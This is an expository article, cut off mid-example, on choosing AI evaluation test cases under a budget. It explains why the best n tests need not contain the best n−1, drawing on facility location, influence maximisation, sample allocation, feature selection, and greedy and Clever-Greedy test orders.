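# Choosing Test Cases Under a Fixed Budget: Why the Best n Tests Need Not Include the Best n−1, and How to Evaluate in Stages

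## Why the best set of tests changes as the budget grows

People evaluate an AI system by running it on test cases and scoring its output. A test case may be a single prompt, a longer scenario or a whole benchmark (a published collection of prompts with a scoring rule), and there are far more test cases than most evaluators can afford to run. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran 18 language models on more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks, or about 1.1 million model-and-prompt pairs. Smola (2026) observes in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* that the cost recurs with every new model and every intermediate version that a developer wants to check.

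Much of this money is spent on redundant information. To take Smola's example, models that do well in college chemistry usually do well in high-school chemistry too. Smola collected the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and found that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation in the scores. So a few well-chosen tests can stand in for a large pool, and the evaluator has to find them.

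In its simplest form the problem has three ingredients: a pool of candidate tests, a budget of n tests, and a score f(S) that measures how much a set S of tests tells the evaluator. The score belongs to the whole set, because what one test adds depends on which others the evaluator runs. The best set for a budget of n is the set of n tests with the highest score. (Where tests differ in price, the budget is a sum of money instead of a count.)

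Budgets often arrive in stages. A team might pay for twenty tests now and, if the results justify it, thirty more in the spring. If the best fifty tests contained the best twenty, the team could buy those twenty first and lose nothing. Solutions for different budgets are *nested* when each smaller set is contained in every larger one. The term comes from McGarvey and Thorsen's *Nested-Solution Facility Location Models*, which applies it to any range of budgets the planner thinks possible. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a family of nested sets, one for each budget, amounts to a ranking, in which the nth item is the one that the set of size n has and the set of size n−1 lacks. Such a ranking of tests is a *test order*. The evaluator runs the first n tests in the order, whatever n turns out to be. *General Bounds for Incremental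 Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser, Groß and Himburg, 2017) sets out the general theory of such growing solutions.

For many reasonable scores the best sets are not nested, and then no test order is best at every budget.

### Five customers on a line

The same difficulty arose earlier in facility location, the branch of operations research that deals with where to put warehouses, clinics and fire stations. In 1964, Hakimi showed in *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians* that at least one node of a communication network is always an optimal site for a single switching centre. A sequel, *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network*, extended the question to p centres. This is the p-median problem, one of the standard problems in the field, in which a planner chooses p sites to minimise the total distance from customers to their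 nearest site.

McGarvey and Thorsen give the smallest useful example. Five customers live along a road one unit long, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a site may open at any of these points. The best single site is the midpoint, where the customers travel 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, a total of 1.5. The total is 1.75 for a site at 0.25 or 0.75, and 2.5 for a site at either end.

With two sites, the lowest possible total is 0.75. Sites at 0.25 and 0.75 achieve it, because two customers live at a site and the other three travel 0.25 each. The pairs 0 and 0.75, and 0.25 and 1, do equally well. None of these three pairs includes the midpoint. If the planner has already built at 0.5 and cannot undo it, each of the four possible second sites gives a total of 1.0, a third more than the best pairs.

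With three sites, two customers have no site of their own and each must travel at least 0.25, so the total distance is at least 0.5. Sites at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach that minimum, so the midpoint, which is the best single site but belongs to no best pair, can belong to a best set of three. Every building order exceeds the minimum total at the first or second step. The order 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 does so only at the second step, and the order 0.25, 0.75, 0.5 does so only at the first, where the total is 1.75 instead of 1.5.

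The passage from sites to tests is short. Let the tests in the pool be the customers and the chosen tests the sites, and replace distance by similarity. Each item in the pool then earns credit for the chosen item most like it:

$$f(S) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in S} w_{ij}$$

Here w_ij is the similarity of items i and j, and a high value of f means that every item in the pool has a good proxy among the tests run. The function f is the *facility location objective*, which Smola traces to a 1977 paper by Cornuéjols and colleagues. Yao and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the texts of the prompts and their reference answers, so they need no earlier test results. Smola measures the similarity of two benchmarks by the correlation between past models' scores on them.

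Suppose the five points are five tests and the similarity of two tests is 1 minus their distance. The midpoint alone scores 3.5 out of a possible 5, the best pair 4.25, and the best pair containing the midpoint 4.0. The ranking is the same as before, but keeping the midpoint lowers the best similarity score by only about 6%, whereas it raises the lowest total distance by a third. Percentage losses from different studies are comparable only if the studies use scales with the same zero point.

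### Six behaviours and three tests

Evaluators often have a list of behaviours to check. *Coverage* here means the number, or share, of those behaviours that at least one chosen test reaches. It is also a facility location objective, with behaviours as the customers and a similarity of 1 if a test reaches a behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Suppose an evaluator has three tests for six behaviours, numbered 1 to 6. Test A reaches behaviours 1, 2, 4 and 5, test B reaches 1, 2 and 3, and test C reaches 4, 5 and 6. If the budget allows only one test, the evaluator should run A, because it reaches the most behaviours. If it allows two, the evaluator should run B and C, which together reach all six. Pairing A with either of them reaches only five, because B adds only behaviour 3 to A's four and C adds only behaviour 6.

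| Behaviours reached | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best set for that budget | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Order A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Order B, C, A | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The same problem arises when programmers change a program and rerun its old tests, because if time is short they want to run the most useful ones first. In *Search Algorithms for Regression Test Case Prioritization*, Li, Harman and Hierons describe a program with eight statements and four tests. Test A executes six statements, more than any other test. Tests C and D together execute all eight, but each adds only one statement to A's six, so starting with A takes three tests to reach full coverage instead of two.

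In these examples, the best single choice is a compromise. The midpoint serves both halves of the road tolerably, and test A covers some of what B covers and some of what C covers. When the budget allows only one choice, this is better than serving one side well. With two choices, each can cover one side, and the compromise then duplicates part of both. Test A covers four behaviours on its own, but it adds only two to those B covers and none to those B and C cover together. B and C do not overlap, so adding C does not reduce what B contributes.

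Church and ReVelle had identified this mechanism by 1974 in *The Maximal Covering Location Problem*. They wanted to place a fixed number of facilities, such as ambulance stations, so that as many people as possible would live within a set distance of one. They warned that a method that adds sites one at a time and never removes any may keep a site that later additions have left "no longer justified".

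### Diminishing returns and greedy selection

The shrinking worth of test A is an instance of a general property. A score is *submodular* if a test never adds more to a larger set than it adds to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for every test v outside T and every pair of sets with S inside T,

$$f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S) \;\geq\; f(T \cup \{v\}) - f(T).$$

Coverage has this property because any behaviour that v newly reaches when added to the larger set is also new when v is added to the smaller one. The facility location objective has it because a new proxy helps only where it beats the best proxy already chosen. Smola gives the example of two near-duplicate chemistry subjects. Once the evaluator has run one, the other adds little.

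Diminishing returns do not guarantee that the best sets are nested. They limit how much a test can add as the set grows, but they allow one test's contribution to fall much faster than another's, which is how A drops from first place to last.

*Greedy selection* is the obvious way to build a set under such a score. It starts with no tests and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, given those already chosen, until the budget is used up. On the six behaviours, it picks A, then B or C, then whichever of those two is left. (Li and colleagues call this method "additional greedy" and use "greedy" for a simpler method that ranks tests by what each reaches alone. In their example, the simpler method ranks B second, although B adds nothing to A.) Greedy selection always yields a test order. If the score is submodular and never falls when tests are added, the method also guarantees at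 least about 63% of the best possible score at every budget.

If the best sets were nested, greedy selection would find each of them in turn, as long as it broke ties the right way. The best set of n would be the best set of n−1 plus one more test, and that test would have to be the best available addition. So if greedy selection falls short for reasons other than a tie, the best sets are not nested. Ivanov and Karras make a related point in *Harvester* about choosing influential people in a network: if the best groups were nested, the problem would not be NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem.

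Church and ReVelle solved 27 covering problems on a network of 55 nodes, both exactly and greedily, and the greedy answer was below the best in more than 60% of them. Apart from ties, each of those failures means that the best set does not contain all the smaller best sets before it. A second method, which tried to exchange one site at a time for a better one after each addition, still missed the best answer in almost half the cases. The losses were modest, as every solution from either method covered at least 90% of what the best one covered. But one facility could generally cover the network's dense area, and Church and ReVelle point out that this first facility supplied most of the coverage in any solution and so hid differences among the rest. The gaps could be larger in a pool of tests without one such dominant member.

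The best set can also change more than once as the budget grows. In one of McGarvey and Thorsen's test problems, with 20 candidate sites and 80 customers, the best single site is not in the best pair, and the best three include a site that is neither the best single site nor in the best pair.

### Starting a cascade in a network

Marketers face a version of this problem when a company gives free samples of a new product to a few people, hoping that they will persuade their friends, who will persuade others. Domingos and Richardson asked which people the company should pick, and Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, gave the question the form that most later work uses. *Influence maximisation* means choosing k people, the seeds, to maximise the expected final number of adopters.

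In one of their two main models, the independent cascade, each new adopter gets one chance to persuade each neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability. If every such probability is 0 or 1, each person has a definite set of others whom a cascade from that person would reach. The influence of several seeds is then the size of the union of their sets, which is coverage again. To reproduce the six behaviours, let A, B and C be three people who always persuade their followers. A's followers are 1, 2, 4 and 5, B's are 1, 2 and 3, and C's are 4, 5 and 6. The best single seed is A with four followers, and the best pair is B and C with six, while either pair that includes A reaches five. Kempe and colleagues also count the seeds as adopters, which would raise these totals to 5, 8 and 7 without changing their order.

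Kempe and colleagues show that influence has diminishing returns even when its spread is uncertain. They imagine tossing all the coins before the cascade starts, one for each link, and keeping only the links whose toss succeeds. Spread in the remaining network is certain, so the influence of a set of seeds is its coverage, which is submodular. The set's expected influence is the average of its coverage over all the ways the coins could fall, weighted by their probabilities. An average of submodular scores is submodular, so expected influence is too. The same reasoning would apply to a test that brings out a behaviour on some runs and misses it on others.

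Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In their other main model, where a person adopts once enough neighbours have, it reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing the most central. The well-connected physicists tended to cluster, so a cascade from one already reached many of the others. Ranking candidates by individual merit is therefore a separate and worse mistake than trusting greedy selection, which at least accounts for what earlier choices cover.

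Some later methods for choosing seeds abandon the single ranking. Ivanov and Karras designed Harvester to return substantially different groups for different budgets. It simulates the coin tosses many times, and each time the surviving links split the network into separate clusters. Every member of the k largest clusters earns a point, where k is the number of seeds the budget allows. The method then picks people by their points, reducing the points of anyone whose neighbour has already been picked. With a budget of one, only members of the largest cluster earn points, but with a budget of ten, members of smaller clusters earn them too, and the ranking changes. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, in *Same bang, fewer bucks*, start from the same observation in a setting where some people cost more to recruit than others. They compute a range of groups with different costs so that the buyer can see the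 trade-off before fixing a budget. The disadvantage of choosing a separate group for each budget is that a group chosen for one budget may be of little use at the next. In *Sketch-based Influence Maximization and Computation*, Cohen, Delling and colleagues (2014) describe a similar limitation as a significant drawback of a rival method, TIM, which works only for a number of seeds fixed in advance, whereas greedy selection produces a sequence that the user can cut off anywhere.

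The score itself can also depend on the budget, as happens in current work on AI benchmarks. Yao and colleagues found that with the full table of similarities, a single well-placed prompt resembles nearly everything in the pool, so the first few choices take almost all the available value and the later ones hardly differ. They therefore keep only the strongest similarities for each prompt, and the number they keep is inversely proportional to the budget. At the same setting, they keep nearly three times as many for a budget of 70 prompts as for a budget of 200. Greedy selection then maximises a different score at each budget, so the set of 70 need not lie inside the set of 200, even though the method adds one prompt at a time.

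### When the best measurement makes a poor partner

The best single test can drop out of the best larger set for reasons other than overlap in coverage. In *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (1974), Cover considered experiments that help an observer decide between two possibilities. In his example, the first experiment leads to fewer wrong decisions than the second if the observer can run only one. If the observer can run two, running the second experiment twice is best and running the first twice is worst.

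A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all systems have a certain flaw. One test gives the right verdict 91% of the time, whether or not the flaw is present. Another never flags a sound system but misses 20% of flawed ones. With a single run, the first test leads to a wrong decision in 9% of cases and the second in 10%. Suppose the budget instead allows two runs, with independent results. When two runs of the first test disagree, the evaluator can only guess, so the error rate stays at 9%. Two runs of the second test both miss a flawed system only 4% of the time, which lowers the overall error rate to 2%. One run of each test gives 5.4%. An evaluator who chose the better single test first, and then the best partner for it, would therefore make nearly three times as many errors as one who had planned for two runs from the start.

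## Which evaluation aims have the problem and which do not

Some evaluation aims never have this problem, and an evaluator can usually identify them before choosing any tests. The best sets are nested if all tests cost the same and each test's contribution doesn't depend on which others are run. They are also nested when the evaluator divides trials among separate categories. A random sample can grow in stages without loss. Nesting can fail when tests overlap, differ in cost, or are useful only in combination.

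### Values that add up

An evaluator may simply want as many failures as possible, perhaps to give developers a large stock of bad outputs to study. Suppose past results give an estimate p_i of the chance that test i produces a failure. The expected number of failures from a set S is then

$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

This holds even if failures on different tests tend to occur together, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. Weighting each failure by its severity gives a sum of the same form.

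The best n tests are the n with the highest values. If a set includes a lower-ranked test in place of one of these, swapping the two improves the set. The best set of n is therefore the best set of n−1 plus the next test on the list, so a team that runs twenty tests now and thirty in the spring loses nothing, as long as it breaks ties the same way both times.

### Dividing trials among categories

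Often the evaluator decides only how many trials to run in each of several categories, such as different kinds of harmful request. Returns usually diminish within a category. The best allocations are still nested, meaning that no category gets fewer trials when the total budget grows, as long as a trial in one category does not change the value of trials in the others.

The method assigns one trial at a time, always to the category where it adds most. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a full proof that this is optimal and credits the result to Fox in 1966 and to Federgruen and Groenevelt in 1986. The proof is an exchange argument. Let λ be the gain from the last trial assigned. Gains never rise from one step to the next, because a new trial leaves the next gain in its own category the same or smaller and does not change the gains in the others.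 So every assigned trial added at least λ, and one more trial in any category would add at most λ. Any other allocation of the same size can be reached by moving trials between categories. Each move loses at least λ and gains at most λ, so the total cannot rise. Since the method never takes a trial back, its allocations are nested.

This is the ranked list again. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) describes the same method for costs, in which every possible step in every category goes into a single list and the K steps that increase the total cost least are chosen. Diminishing returns guarantee that a category's second trial never ranks above its first.

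Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how many failures a system would produce on a large pool of prompts in two categories, and runs a random sample from each. The variance of the estimate, which measures how far off it is likely to be, is, apart from a constant, the sum over categories of N²S²/n, where N is the number of prompts in the category, S is the standard deviation of their results and n is the number of trials. If N times S is 3 in the first category and 1 in the second, in suitable units, the evaluator has to minimise 9/n₁ + 1/n₂.

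Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, a report for the US Census Bureau, solves problems of this kind by splitting the variance into steps:

$$\frac{1}{n} = 1 - \frac{1}{1 \cdot 2} - \frac{1}{2 \cdot 3} - \cdots - \frac{1}{(n-1)\,n}$$

Each term is the reduction from one more trial, and the terms shrink as a category gets more trials, so the exchange argument applies. In the example, successive extra trials reduce the sum by 4.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.45 in the first category, and by 0.5 and 0.17 in the second.

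| Total trials | Best allocation | 9/n₁ + 1/n₂ | Gain from one more in category 1 | Gain from one more in category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (4, 1) | 3.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 6 | (4, 2) | 2.75 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The second category gets its second trial only after the first has four. With six trials, the next-best allocation is (5, 1), at 2.8.

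Wright shows that the method also works when each category has a minimum and a maximum number of trials. According to *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018), Federgruen and Groenevelt proved more generally that it works on any polymatroid, a system of limits on groups of categories where the limits themselves have diminishing returns. One example is a cap on each category plus a cap on all the cybersecurity categories combined.

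Careless rounding can spoil this. Neyman's 1934 rule, standard in survey sampling, gives each category a share of the trials proportional to N times S. For six trials in the example, the shares are 4.5 and 1.5, which must be rounded to whole numbers. Wright (2012) pointed out that dividing a sample among categories is the same problem as dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. OpenStax's *Fairness in Apportionment Methods* recounts how the chief clerk of the Census Bureau, working from the 1880 census, found that Alabama would receive eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. The method responsible gave each state the whole part of its share, then awarded the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions.

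Dividing trials in proportion to category size can cause the same problem. Suppose three categories hold 6, 6 and 2 of every 14 prompts. With ten trials, their shares are 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43. Rounding these down and giving leftover trials to the categories with the largest fractions produces 4, 4 and 2. With eleven trials, the shares are 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, and the same method produces 5, 5 and 1. A team that had already run the first ten would have one trial too many in the small category. If results vary equally in all three categories, minimising the variance gives 4, 4 and 2 for ten trials and adds the eleventh to a large category.

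The one-at-a-time method also suits an evaluator who wants to find at least one failure in as many categories as possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation*, which is about dividing a language model's attempts among questions, scores m attempts at a question by the chance that at least one is right, 1 − (1−p)^m, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. If p is instead the chance that each trial in a category exposes a failure, the same formula gives the chance that m independent trials expose at least one. After m trials, the next one adds p(1−p)^m to that chance.

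Suppose each trial in one category has a 0.5 chance of exposing a failure, and each trial in another has a 0.1 chance. Successive trials in the first category add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 to the chance of exposing at least one failure there, and those in the second add 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The first three trials should therefore go to the first category and the next five to the second. If trials in the same category tend to fail together, the later ones add less than the formula implies. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* uses the formula only to rank questions, not to predict how many the model will get right.

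### Random samples

An evaluator who wants to know how often a system fails can use a random sample and does not need a best set. If the evaluator shuffles the pool once and runs the tests in that order, the first n tests are a simple random sample for every n, because every set of n tests is equally likely to come first. Running twenty tests now and the next thirty in the spring therefore gives the same kind of sample as running fifty at once, as long as the evaluator does not use the results to decide when to stop.

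Shuffling works well with categories. The evaluator shuffles each category's prompts separately, uses the one-at-a-time method to choose the category for the next trial, and takes the next prompt on that category's list. Both the number of trials in each category and the particular prompts are then nested.

A carefully chosen set of tests can represent the pool better than a random sample of the same size, but the best set of n tests need not include the best set of n−1.

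### Counting distinct failures

Whether an evaluator counts every failure or only distinct ones can determine whether the best pair of tests includes the best single test. Suppose all six behaviours in the earlier example are failures. If repeats count, test A with B or C yields seven failures and B with C yields six, so the best pair includes A, the best single test. If only distinct failures count, the best pair is B and C, which excludes A. An evaluator who merges duplicate reports after running the tests has switched from counting every failure to counting distinct ones, perhaps without noticing.

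The exchange proof fails here because running A reduces what B adds from three failures to one, whereas a trial in one category does not change the gains in the others. In practice, then, the key question is whether a single test can cover more than one of the evaluator's categories. Short prompts that each probe a single weakness may fit the category model quite well. A long scenario in which an AI system browses, writes code and sends email can expose failures of many kinds and is likely to behave like test A.

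Representing a large suite of benchmarks has the same difficulty, because the chosen tests compete to stand in for the same items.

### Bounding the worst gap

Some evaluators care less about a total than about their weakest spot. If the weak spot is a category, the best allocations are nested. Suppose each category has a gap that narrows with every trial in it, such as the margin of error on its failure rate, and the evaluator wants the largest gap to be as small as possible. The best method gives each new trial to the category whose gap is currently the largest. Each category received its last trial when its gap was the largest of all, so without that trial its gap would be at least as large as the largest gap now. An allocation with a smaller worst gap would need all the trials handed out so far and at least one more. (*Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* also notes a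 link between minimising a sum over categories and minimising the worst of them.)

Nesting fails if the gap is instead the distance from a behaviour to the nearest test. On the road with five customers, the best single site is the midpoint, which leaves nobody more than 0.5 away. Two sites at 0.25 and 0.75 bring everyone within 0.25. But if the planner has already built at the midpoint, any second site still leaves a customer at one end or the other 0.5 away, so the worst case does not improve.

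### Tests that differ in cost

When tests take different amounts of time, nesting can fail even if their values add up. Suppose one test takes 2 hours and is worth 3, another takes 3 hours and is worth 5, and the two together are worth 8. Only the shorter test fits in 2 hours, but with 3 hours the best choice is the longer test alone. An evaluator who has already spent 2 hours on the shorter test can't finish the longer one until the budget reaches 5 hours, and until then has a value of 3 instead of 5. An evaluator who starts with the longer test will have completed nothing if the budget stops at 2 hours.

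A ranking can still work if the evaluator knows the budget before starting and may skip any test that does not fit. In this example, ranking the longer test first then gives the best result at every budget. With 2 hours the evaluator skips it and runs the shorter test, with 3 hours runs the longer one, and with 5 hours runs both. Skipping does not help when the hours arrive in stages, because the shorter test has already used two hours by the time the third arrives. The problem also disappears if the evaluator can stop a test partway and keep a proportional share of its value, which might be roughly true of a long benchmark made up of many similar prompts. Ranking by value per hour is then best at every budget.

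The loss can be much larger than in this example. *Fractionally Subadditive Maximization under an Incremental Knapsack Constraint* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2021) gives a case that translates into a 1-hour test worth 1 and a 100-hour test worth 100. To have any value after one hour, an order must start with the small test. The large test then does not fit within 100 hours, so the evaluator has 1 instead of 100. One more hour would eliminate the loss, which suggests that a team in this position should ask for a slightly larger budget before giving up on its order.

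Unequal costs also cause the problem when trials are divided among categories. Wright gives the example of a population in three groups, where each observation costs $9, $4 and $1 respectively and each group needs at least one. With $26, the allocation with the lowest variance is 2, 1 and 4 observations. With $27, it is 2, 2 and 1, because the extra dollar and the $3 saved by making three fewer observations in the cheapest group pay for a second observation in the middle group. An evaluator who has already spent the $26 can only buy a fifth observation in the cheapest group, which leaves the variance about 23% above the lowest possible for $27.

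### Tests that are worth something only together

Some tests are informative only in combination with others. To check whether an AI system that screens job applications discriminates, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The auditor can't learn anything about discrimination from a single score, however carefully they chose the application.

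Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Maximization via Continuization*, give the bare form of this problem, with three items a, b and c. In the audit, b and c would be the two matched applications and a some minor check that stands on its own. The score is

$$f(S) = \begin{cases} M & \text{if } S \text{ contains both } b \text{ and } c,\\ 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains } a \text{ but not both } b \text{ and } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

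The best single test is a, worth 1, but the best pair is b and c, worth M. An order that starts with a is worth only 1 at a budget of two, because b or c alone adds nothing. An order that starts with b or c is worth nothing at a budget of one. Since M can be as large as one likes, there is no limit to how far a fixed order can fall short.

Overlap between tests never causes unlimited losses in this way. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* explains the difference with a property called *accountability*: every set contains at least one test whose removal lowers the set's value by no more than the average value per test. The pair b and c fails this, because the average is M/2 and removing either test loses all of M. Disser and colleagues prove that accountability is equivalent to being able to build any set of n tests in an order where the first i tests always deliver at least i/n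 of its value. Every submodular score that never falls when tests are added is accountable, including the one in the coverage example, where B alone gives half of what B and C give together. Accountability limits the loss from adding tests in a fixed order, but the best sets still need not be nested.

The obvious remedy for matched pairs is to treat each pair as one test that costs two units. If the pool contains only pairs and their values add, the evaluator can rank the pairs, and the best sets are nested again as long as the budget grows by two units at a time. If the pool also contains single tests, the options have unequal costs. A team that has spent one unit of a two-unit budget on test a can no longer afford the pair. It is better to release the money in amounts that pay for whole pairs.

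### Choosing measurements for a verdict

An evaluator deciding whether a system has a certain flaw faces a problem that statisticians studied in the 1960s and 1970s: how to choose the measurements that best sort items into two classes. They judged a set of measurements by the probability of a wrong decision. Ranking the measurements individually and taking the top ones does not always give the best set, even when the measurements are independent within each class, so that none repeats another's mistakes.

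In an example due to Elashoff and colleagues, the best measurement pairs better with the third best than with the second. In Toussaint's more extreme example, as Cover summarises it, the two measurements that are worst individually form the best pair, and the two that are best individually form the worst pair. Cover's own example, described earlier, needs only two experiments.

Frank, Geiger and Yakhini (2012), in *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm*, work out a case with ten independent measurements, five each of two types. A single measurement of type A leads to a wrong decision 19.45% of the time, compared with 20.76% for type B. Five of type A reduce the error to 2.53%, but the best set of five is all type B, with an error of 2.29%. Greedy selection picks A every time. Even a version that can replace two earlier choices at each step stays with A, because B's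 advantage appears only after a larger change. Frank and colleagues attribute the reversal to type B's greater divergence, another measure of how well the two classes are separated, which matters more as measurements accumulate.

Decision error does not always have diminishing returns, either. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012), which is about shortlisting clinical signs for diagnosing scrapie, a disease of sheep, gives a numerical example. A diagnosis without any signs is wrong 30% of the time. Using the better of two signs reduces the error by 8 points, to 22%, and adding the other reduces it by another 9.7, to 12.3%. Sometimes a sign does not reduce the error at all until another is added. So the usual guarantee for greedy selection does not apply, and a team that stops testing because its latest test added little may miss a next test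 that would have added a lot.

There is no general shortcut for finding the best set of tests. *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) proves that the possible sets can be ranked in any order in which adding measurements never makes a set worse, even when the measurements are normally distributed. *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification* (Peña and Nilsson) extends the result to measurements with any fixed number of possible outcomes. If a search method skips a set of a given size, some probability distribution makes that set the best, by as large a factor as one likes. These are worst cases, and they do not show that ordinary pools of tests behave this badly. But checking that the tests are independent is not enough to rule the problem out.

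The search is easier for teams that only want to drop redundant tests. Peña and Nilsson also report that, under mild assumptions, the smallest set that decides as accurately as the whole pool is unique. An evaluator who knows the relevant probabilities can find it by removing tests one at a time whenever the removal does not reduce accuracy. Fixing the number of tests in advance makes the search hard.

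### From aim to diagnosis

The table assumes equal costs. Where costs differ, the best sets may fail to be nested whatever the aim.

| Evaluation aim | Are the best sets nested? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Count failures, including repeats | Yes; rank tests by expected failures | Whether anyone will merge duplicates later |
| Find distinct failures | Not in general | Nested if each failure belongs to one category and trials within a category are interchangeable |
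| Represent a large suite | Not in general | Whether a random sample, which can grow in stages, would be good enough |
| Estimate a rate | Yes, for a shuffled list or an optimal division among categories | Whether rounded percentages take trials away from a category as the budget grows |
| Bound the worst gap among categories | Yes; give each trial to the category with the largest gap | Whether a trial affects only its own category |
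| Bound the distance from any behaviour to its nearest test | Not in general | Whether an early, central test would leave both extremes uncovered |
| Compare matched pairs | Only if the pairs' values add and the budget pays for whole pairs | Whether the pool also contains single tests |
| Decide whether a system has a flaw | Not in general, even with independent tests | Whether the best single test is still worth running in a larger set |

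## Building one test order that serves every budget

When the best sets are not nested and nobody knows when the budget will run out, the evaluator can still aim for an order whose first n tests are never much worse than the best n.

The usual measure of success is the *competitive ratio*. Let OPT(n) be the value of the best set of n tests, and let S_n be the first n tests in the order. The order's competitive ratio is

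$$\rho = \max_{n} \frac{\mathrm{OPT}(n)}{f(S_n)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the order is best at every budget. A ratio of 1.25 means it always reaches at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of the best value. In the earlier example with six behaviours, the order A, B, C has a ratio of 6/5, because it reaches five behaviours instead of six at a budget of two. The order B, C, A reaches three instead of four at a budget of one, which gives it a ratio of 4/3, so A should go first by this measure.

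A method for building orders also has a competitive ratio, the worst ratio it produces on any pool. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* treats the problem as a game in which the evaluator knows the pool and the score in full from the start, and an opponent decides only when to stop.

### Why greedy selection always reaches 63%

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection has a competitive ratio of at most e/(e−1), or about 1.582, if the score is submodular and never falls when tests are added. The proof uses the gap, OPT(k) − f(S), which is the difference in value between the best set of k tests, for any k, and the set S that the evaluator has already run.

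1. If the evaluator now ran every test in the best set as well, the total value would be at least OPT(k), because extra tests never lower it. Together, those tests would therefore add at least the whole gap.
2. Suppose the evaluator ran them one after another. Because returns diminish, each would add no more at its turn than it would add to S right now. Their separate gains, all measured now, must therefore sum to at least the gap. There are at most k of them, so at least one would add 1/k of the gap or more.
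3. Greedy selection takes the test with the largest gain in the whole pool, so its pick also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap before it. If running no tests is worth nothing, the gap starts at OPT(k), and after n picks

$$\mathrm{OPT}(k) - f(S_n) \;\leq\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n} \mathrm{OPT}(k) \;\leq\; e^{-n/k}\,\mathrm{OPT}(k).$$

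When n equals k, the gap is at most 1/e, or 37%, so the greedy set is worth at least 63% of the best set of the same size. The guarantee is higher for small budgets: 75% for two tests, 70% for three and 65% for ten.

Greedy selection doesn't use k, so the same order satisfies the inequality for every k, and the evaluator can order the tests without knowing the budget. The inequality also shows how much extra testing would make up for a poor order. The first 2k greedy tests are worth at least 86% as much as the best set of k tests, and the first 3k are worth at least 95% as much.

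### Separating the cost of commitment from the cost of computation

No fast method can guarantee more than greedy selection does. Bienkowski and colleagues credit Nemhauser and Wolsey, and later Vondrák, with showing that any method with a better guarantee must score exponentially many sets. Feige showed that the limit applies even to coverage unless P = NP, that is, unless fast exact methods exist for a large family of problems where nobody has found one.

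These limits apply even when the evaluator knows the budget in advance and needs only one set. The 63% figure therefore measures how hard it is to find good sets, not how much an evaluator loses by committing to an order. In June 2026, Bienkowski and colleagues studied that loss by assuming unlimited computing time. They proved that every pool with a submodular score has an order with a ratio of at most 1.373, which means it achieves at least about 73% of the best value at every budget. They also found a pool where no order has a ratio below 1.25, so no order achieves more than 80% of the best value at every budget. They did not determine where the true limit lies between those two figures.

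Their method, Clever-Greedy, starts from the best set for every budget and works towards a few of those sets in turn, one in each phase.

1. Find the best set of k tests, and its value OPT(k), for every k. Start with an empty order and a previous target size of 0.
2. Among all sizes k larger than the previous target size k′, choose the one that maximises (OPT(k) − OPT(k′)) / k.
3. Take the best set of that size and add those of its tests that are not yet in the order, one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most.
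4. When the whole target set is in the order, return to step 2 with its size as the new k′. Stop when the order contains the whole pool.

The fraction in step 2 is a guaranteed rate of progress. The order is worth at least OPT(k′) when a phase begins, because it contains the previous target set, and at least OPT(k) when the phase ends. The phase takes at most k tests, and fewer if the new target shares tests with earlier ones. The increase is divided by k rather than k − k′ because the two targets may share no tests.

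### Twelve behaviours and five tests

An example shows how the two methods differ. An evaluator wants to check twelve behaviours, labelled b1 to b4, c1 to c4 and d1 to d4. Test B covers all four b behaviours, test C covers all four c behaviours, and test D covers all four d behaviours. Test A covers b1, b2, c1, c2 and d1, and test E covers b3, c3, d2 and d3.

The best single test is A, which covers five behaviours. The best pair is A and E, which cover nine because they do not overlap. The best set of three is B, C and D, which cover all twelve.

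Greedy selection starts with A. Test E would then add four behaviours, D three, and B and C two each, so E comes second. A and E together miss only b4, c4 and d4, but each of those requires a separate test, so covering every behaviour takes all five tests.

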